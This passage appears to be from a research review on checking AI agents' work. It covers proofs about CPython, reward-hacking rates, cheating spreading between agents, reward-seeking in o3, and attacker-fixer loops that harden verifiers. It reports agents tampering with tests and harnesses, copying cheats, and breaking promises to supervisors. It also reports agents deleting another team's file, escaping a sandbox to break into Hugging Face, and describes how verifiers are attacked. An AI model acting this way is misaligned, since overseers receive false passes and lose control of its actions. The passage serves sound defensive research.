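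Andrews and Zhang first asked the agents to prove at least one thing about every function. The agents did so, and Lean accepted every proof, but a later review rejected more than half of the functions it examined, including 79% of those in one file. Many of the theorems established almost nothing. One theorem about the range function established only that any number it returns is at least zero. The reviewing agent now checks whether a broken version of the function could satisfy the same theorem. Three broken versions of the range function satisfy this one: one that always crashes and so never returns a number, one that returns 0 for very large numbers, and one that is off by one when counting down. A theorem that the function always returns the right count rules out all three.

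This is a practical test for any specification because it doesn't require a reference. Someone only has to think of plausible mistakes and check whether the specification rules them out. In the largest of the ten files whose history Andrews and Zhang show, the reviewer accepted none of the 142 functions in its first review and 135 by its fifth. But in another file of 39 functions, the number accepted fell from 34 to 29 in one round, because when an accepted proof turns out to be wrong about real Python, the agents remove everything that relied on it.

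A theorem proved about a copy of a program can be false of the original. In the copy of Python's fast JSON encoder, which turns data into text, requests for memory always succeeded. Real Python can run out of memory, so a valid proof about the copy was wrong about the real encoder. Andrews and Zhang caught several such errors by also testing each accepted statement against the real program, though these tests cover only the inputs someone tries.

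By November 2026, the project had 613,318 lines of Lean and 18,898 theorems and lemmas, and 4,071 functions had passed review, covering 16% of CPython. The work also led to 418 bug reports, mostly for small bugs, but about 55 of the bugs let ordinary Python code crash the interpreter or corrupt its memory. The bugs are more persuasive evidence than the number of theorems, because anyone can reproduce a crash, whereas the count of accepted functions depends on the second agent's judgement.

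### How narrow a proved property can be

A proof can also cover very little of what users want from a program, even when it is about the real code and its specification is correct. One reason to settle for a narrow property is that a full proof takes a lot of work. Thakur and colleagues cite a report that seL4, a verified operating system kernel, took at least 20 person-years to develop.

Suppose an agent proves that certain test programs built from a software library can't crash with a memory error if they run a single thread (one sequence of instructions at a time) and their inputs stay within a set size. The proof doesn't show that the library gives right answers, since a sorting function that always returned an empty list could have the same kind of proof. It also doesn't cover larger inputs, several threads, or programs that call the library in ways the test programs don't.

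Attackers often take over programs through memory errors, so proving that a library has none is valuable even when nothing else about it is proved. But a reader could easily take the label "verified" to mean that the library works correctly. An agent choosing a library could make the same mistake if it saw only the label. It would need the theorem itself, including its limits on inputs and threads, to tell whether the proof covers its planned use of the code.

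## How often do agents pass a check without doing the task, and what prevents it?

The sorting function that drops repeated values can be an honest mistake that weak tests fail to catch. In reward hacking, the agent passes the tests without really attempting the task, for example by writing a function that stores the expected output for each test. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper by the team that develops the Qwen models, attributes ordinary false passes to weak tests and reward hacking to the agent actively exploiting a gap in the check.

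A check gives the same verdict whether the agent did the task or passed without doing it, so someone has to look at the work or at how the agent produced it. The agent's motive matters less. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), defines cheating as an action outside the task's scope or against its rules that reaches the goal by an unintended shortcut, whether or not the model meant to deceive anyone.

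An agent can cheat a hard verifier by altering the check, by finding the answer instead of working it out, or by satisfying only the tested cases. The Qwen team looked for this in one model's attempts at bug-fixing tasks. The team had already removed later changes from the projects' histories and cut off network access for tasks that didn't need it. The model passed 60.0% of the time overall.

| Behaviour | Kind | Share of attempts | Pass rate |
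|---|---|---|---|
| Tampering with tests | Altering the check | 3.7% | 47.3% |
| Tampering with the harness | Altering the check | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Searching the project's history | Finding the answer | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Looking up a fix elsewhere | Finding the answer | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieving the published solution | Finding the answer | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Fitting the code to visible tests | Only the tested cases | 30.0% | 51.6% |

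Most of these behaviours were associated with a below-average pass rate, which the paper cites as evidence that the clean-up worked. The rate could also be low because agents take shortcuts mainly on tasks they can't solve. Agents rarely retrieved the published solution, but when they did, their pass rate was 12 percentage points above average, so training would tend to reinforce this behaviour.

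### What the cheating rates measure

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, reports how often agents cheated on ordinary tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives a rate of 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and describes the test, which has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times.

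The score is an average over 25 scenarios, so a model that cheated in a fifth of its runs in one scenario and never in the others would score 0.8%. A rate that low depends heavily on which scenarios Gray Swan chose. The test also covers behaviour other than false passes. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of build files deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using, and finished without filing a report.

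A model's low cheating rate on one test is weak evidence about its rate on another. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) planted shortcuts in 21 games so that a program could count the cheating without anyone having to judge it. A model's rate in one setting did not predict its rate in another. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) applies the same method to command-line tasks and tests whether a warning in the prompt also prevents cheats it doesn't describe.

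AISI counts attempts to cheat, including failed ones, in tests of hacking skill. Every model it tested tried to cheat at least some of the time, and more capable models did not consistently cheat more or less than weaker ones. A language model searched the records for cheating and may have missed some, so the true rates may be higher. In one test, which a set-up error had made impossible to solve, a model tried and failed to get into AISI's own systems by running code on an outside service. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

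Asking the agent afterwards is an unreliable way to detect cheating. AISI found that models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and that their written reasoning often didn't mention it.

Other figures measure how many tasks an agent could pass by cheating if it tried. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) told three models to look for shortcuts in 1,968 command-line tasks, and the models found them in 323 (16%). *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by an overlapping team, gives 409 of 1,860 (22%). For the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, the first paper gives 13 and the second gives 47. Both papers used the same three models and report the same 3,632 successful cheats, so the figures probably differ because of how the papers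 counted tasks.

Evidence from everyday use is thinner. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want* collects 3,607 public complaints about agents. A language model labelled 217 of them (6%) as reward hacking and 45 as test tampering. Nobody has verified the complaints, and the 6% is a share of complaints, not of all the work agents did.

### How cheating spreads between agents

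Agents can learn to cheat from one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, using programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could report the faulty test or submit correct code and fail.

Agents running GPT-5.6 Luna broke the rule 7% of the time when they worked alone. In teams, each agent could read its teammates' code and see whether it had passed the tests. Of the agents that saw a cheat that had passed, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. By contrast, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat that had passed.

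An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Agents can learn how to pass the faulty test even from a rejected cheat, so it would make sense for a harness to delete rejected cheats from anything other agents can read, as well as labelling them.

Warnings from honest agents helped more. With one cheater in the team, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody warned them, 12 cheated after one warning, and 2 cheated after two warnings. But when the record marked the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label.

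The cheating also carried over to new work. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. The rate was 39% when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, so starting a new conversation for each task looks like an easy precaution.

These rates are probably higher than in ordinary work, because agents could not pass honestly and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. But tests that reject correct code are common, as the audits of SWE-Bench Pro found. If a task's tests reject every correct solution, only cheating earns a reward, so reducing false fails should also reduce reward hacking.

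### Does training teach models to please the grader?

Training could produce a more general tendency to work out what the grader rewards and do that. This is hard to detect, because a model with this tendency behaves like an honest one whenever the grader rewards the right thing. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for it by training two copies of a model on invented documents to give them different beliefs. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. If each copy then does what it believes the grader rewards, the model is following the grader.

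Højmark and colleagues applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run, which included no safety training. In one test, the model could complete the task only by breaking an explicit promise it had made to a supervisor. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
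|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version had broken its promise about as often before it saw any documents, so the larger change was the fall to 9%. It kept its promises when it believed that honesty earned the reward. In 14 coding tests about harmless style choices, such as which quotation marks to use, later versions also chose what the grader preferred more often on average, though the trend varied between tests.

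This result comes from one training run, and released models may behave differently because they also get safety training. Practice at cheating seems to make a model more inclined to cheat. A version of the open model gpt-oss-120b trained to cheat on tests shifted towards the grader's supposed preference by 86 points on average, compared with 33 for the original. Such a model could pass a good check honestly and still look for a shortcut when it next meets a poor one.

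### Repairing a check by attacking it

Developers usually repair a verifier after someone notices a cheat. Zhong and colleagues automated the search with three language-model agents, which work in a loop:

1. The attacker tries to pass the check without doing the task. It gets up to three tries.
2. If it succeeds, the fixer studies the attack and patches the verifier to reject it.
3. The solver attempts the task honestly. The patch stays only if the solver passes.
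4. The attacker tries again on the patched verifier, until it fails or the loop reaches its limit.

The attacker can read the verifier's code, so a fairly weak model can find faults that a stronger one without that access might find only by luck. Fixers also share repairs to code that many tasks use. On KernelBench, which tests the writing of fast GPU programs, the final verifier for one task contained repairs from 13 other tasks.

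Gemini 3 Flash attacked the verifiers and fixed them. Zhong and colleagues then tested the repaired verifiers with stronger models that couldn't read the code. The "known cheats" in the table are cheats that other people had published and that Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to carry out.

| Benchmark | Attempt | Passed before repair | Passed after |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelBench | Attack by Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0% |
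| KernelBench | Attack by Claude Opus 4.7 | 61% | 0% |
| KernelBench | Known cheats | 62% | 0% |
| Terminal-Bench, 77 tasks | Attack by Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39% | 17% |
| Terminal-Bench, 77 tasks | Known cheats | 50% | 39% |

The first two zeros come from 49 attacks by each model on a single task, so the true rate could still be about 6%. All the KernelBench tasks in the study use the same verifier, so one task is a reasonable test of it. Terminal-Bench is harder to repair because its tasks have little in common. A few tasks can't be repaired by changing the verifier. One requires the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, but inside the task's container the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion.

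The repairs also caused false fails. On Terminal-Bench, the share of honest attempts that passed fell from 76.1% to 65.2%. If 100 of 1,000 attempts are attacks and the rest are honest, the repairs stop about 22 false passes but reject about 98 honest attempts that would have passed before. The two numbers would be equal if about a third of attempts were attacks. This comparison somewhat understates the value of the repairs, because false passes do more harm than false fails in training on hard tasks, and some of the newly rejected attempts may have been wrong.

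On KernelBench, the final verifier at first rejected every honest solution. To save time, Zhong and colleagues had tested each patch on one stored solution instead of using a solver. That solution didn't use the standard way of loading custom code, so it still passed after a patch blocked that method. After the fixer relaxed two of the defences, honest attempts by the two models passed 98% and 92% of the time, and no attacks succeeded.

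Zeng and colleagues improved the loop in October 2026. They first moved the verifier to a separate sandbox that receives only the files the agent was supposed to produce, so the agent can't edit the verifier. Each patch then had to pass a reviewer that looked for weakened checks, accept known good solutions, and let a fresh solver pass. GPT-5.6 Luna repaired 102 Terminal-Bench tasks. The table shows how often the stronger Claude Opus 5 passed.

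| State of the verifier | Honest attempts | Attacks without the code | Attacks with the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 99.3% |
| Separate sandbox | 94.4% | 30.1% | 96.1% |
| After 2 rounds of repair | 92.8% | 18.3% | 76.8% |
| After 15 rounds | 91.2% | 12.1% | 63.1% |
| After repair with no checks on patches | 71.2% | 7.5% | 57.5% |

Checking the patches preserved about 20 points of honest passes but let through about 5 points more attacks, a much better tradeoff than in June. The separate sandbox achieved most of the reduction in successful attacks by attackers who couldn't read the verifier's code. It did so without losing any honest passes, so it is the obvious place to start.

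When attackers could read the verifier's code, 40% to 63% of their attacks still worked across the three models tested on Terminal-Bench. On KernelBench, 44% to 81% worked, although almost none did without the code. The zeros from June may therefore also have depended on keeping the verifier secret. All these attack rates depend on a soft verifier, because Zeng and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol decide which passes were cheats, and it was also one of the attackers.

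### Veritas: writing a verifier for each task

Repair requires an existing verifier, and most tasks people give agents don't have one. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that writes a verifier from the task description and starting files, without seeing a solution. The harness gives a coding agent a list of the evidence the verifier will have, a library of rules that tasks in a field often leave unstated, and nine principles for writing checks. One principle is to check results and ignore details the task leaves open.

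The list also ranks the evidence, because an agent can claim to have done something it hasn't. In one customer-service task, a verifier from an ordinary harness accepted a run because the conversation contained a date of birth, although the database showed no identity check. Veritas's verifier relied on the database and rejected the run.

Zhang and colleagues scored the verifiers by comparing their verdicts with those of each benchmark's official verifier. Most of the work to be judged was made for the purpose, such as a reference solution, an empty attempt, or a correct patch with one line missing. The researchers first tested the official verifiers too, and dropped tasks where, for example, repeated runs gave different verdicts. The score is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

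kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If both verifiers pass half of the attempts, they would agree on half by chance. If they actually agree on 90%, their agreement corrected for chance is (0.9 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.8. A missing verdict counts as a wrong one.

| Benchmark | Veritas | Best of seven ordinary harnesses |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 0.79 | 0.73 |
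| SWE-bench Verified | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| TB-Science | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Terminal-Bench | 0.47 | 0.39 |

All of these verifiers came from the same model, GLM-5.2. With GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's harness beat Veritas on all three benchmarks that gave a usable result, so Veritas's advantage may shrink with stronger models.

Veritas's verifiers erred mostly by rejecting correct work. On Terminal-Bench, they accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. If such a verifier were used as a reward, honest work would often fail, as it does in Vaid's experiments. Zhang and colleagues have not yet tried the verifiers in a training loop. The scores are also weak evidence of resistance to reward hacking, because an empty or broken attempt is much easier to reject than a deliberate cheat.

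### Can a fixed verifier keep up?

*The Verification Horizon* argues that no fixed verifier can remain an effective source of reward as models improve, so developers have to keep rebuilding the verifier as they train the model. People can't state everything they want in advance, so a verifier can only approximate it. Training pushes a model towards whatever the verifier accepts, including work that people wouldn't want, and a stronger model finds more ways to get such work accepted.

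The Qwen team tried this on bug-fixing tasks by adding a monitor to the tests. The monitor examined the commands, network access and edits in each attempt, and lowered the reward when it found signs of cheating. After each stretch of training, an agent reviewed recent attempts for new ways of cheating, and those that recurred were added to the monitor's list. The table shows averages over three versions of SWE-bench.

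| Result | Trained without monitor | Trained with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed, no cheating detected | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed, cheating detected | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| All passes | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The total pass rate fell by nearly 8 percentage points, while the rate of apparently honest passes rose by 20 points. A developer who looked only at test results would have chosen the worse model. But the monitor used in training also measured the outcome, so a pass achieved with a cheat missing from its list counts as honest. The integrity audit for proofs, described earlier, has the same weakness.

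The repair experiments support part of the argument. In one Terminal-Bench task, the attacker found a new way past the verifier after each of several repairs. Over the last five of the 15 rounds, the success rate of attacks that used the verifier's code fell by only 4 percentage points. Training can give a model something close to knowledge of the verifier's code, because the model can make thousands of attempts and learn from each verdict.

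However, a stronger model doesn't automatically defeat a check built with a weaker one. In both studies, weaker models repaired the checks, and stronger models then cheated successfully much less often. AISI's finding that cheating doesn't clearly rise with capability also counts slightly against the argument, though it concerns how often models try to cheat rather than how well they could.

The claim doesn't hold for verifiers with a complete specification. A program that correctly adds numbers doesn't become a worse check on sums when the model improves. Stronger models did expose bugs in Lean's kernel, but developers could fix them, and con-leche has a proof that rules out most errors of that kind. The paper also cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can decide for every program whether it behaves as intended. But an agent can still supply a proof about one program for a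 kernel to check.

The argument is strongest for tests of ordinary software, where nobody has written down everything the user wants. It is still unclear how often such tests need rebuilding. The Qwen team compared training with a monitor it kept updating to training with no monitor, so the result doesn't show how much the updates contributed. Measuring that would require a comparison with a monitor left unchanged from the start of training.
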